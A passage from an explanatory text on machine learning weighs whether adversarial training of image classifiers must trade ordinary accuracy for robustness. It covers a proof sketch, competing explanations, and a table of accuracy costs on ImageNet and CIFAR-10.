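1. After the attack, inputs of class +1 look like ordinary inputs of class −1, except that the first coordinate is +1 in 90% of cases instead of 10%.
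2. Any particular input is therefore at most nine times as common among attacked inputs of class +1 as among ordinary inputs of class −1.
3. A classifier that labels such an input +1 is right about the attacked one and wrong about the ordinary one.
4. Its accuracy under attack is thus at most nine times its ordinary error rate, and the same holds with the classes exchanged. At 99% ordinary accuracy, it can't exceed 9%.

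The example depends on overlapping classes: both can produce the same values in the 900 coordinates, so inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close together there. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are well separated at the usual radii, and they conclude that for such data the trade-off comes from current training methods. The proof of Tsipras and colleagues is valid, but its assumptions don't match those measurements. However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* showed that training may be unable to find a robust classifier even for separated data.

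If the trade-off comes from training methods, better methods should reduce it. Results from Kaufmann and colleagues and from Li and colleagues allow a rough check.

| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.1% | 63.9% | 12.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.8% | 76.1% | 7.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.8% | 86.5% | 9.3 |
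| The same, with generated training images | 95.8% | 92.4% | 3.4 |

Adversarial training loses less accuracy with the newer architecture, and much less with extra training images. The last row understates the loss somewhat, because the ordinary network didn't receive the extra images. Even so, accuracy and robustness have improved together over the years. The top CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's ranking beats most older adversarially trained networks on both. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation better than a fixed trade-off between the two, although some accuracy is still lost in all of these comparisons.

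*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, a 2026 position paper, offers a different account. It argues that networks gain accuracy from shortcuts that work only in the training distribution, like the water behind the birds, so methods that discourage shortcuts lower accuracy on test data from that distribution. On this account, some of the lost accuracy would have vanished on new data anyway. The results on changed data give little support for this in the case of adversarial training. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 11 points less accurate than its counterpart on the original CIFAR-10 images and 16 points less accurate on changed data.
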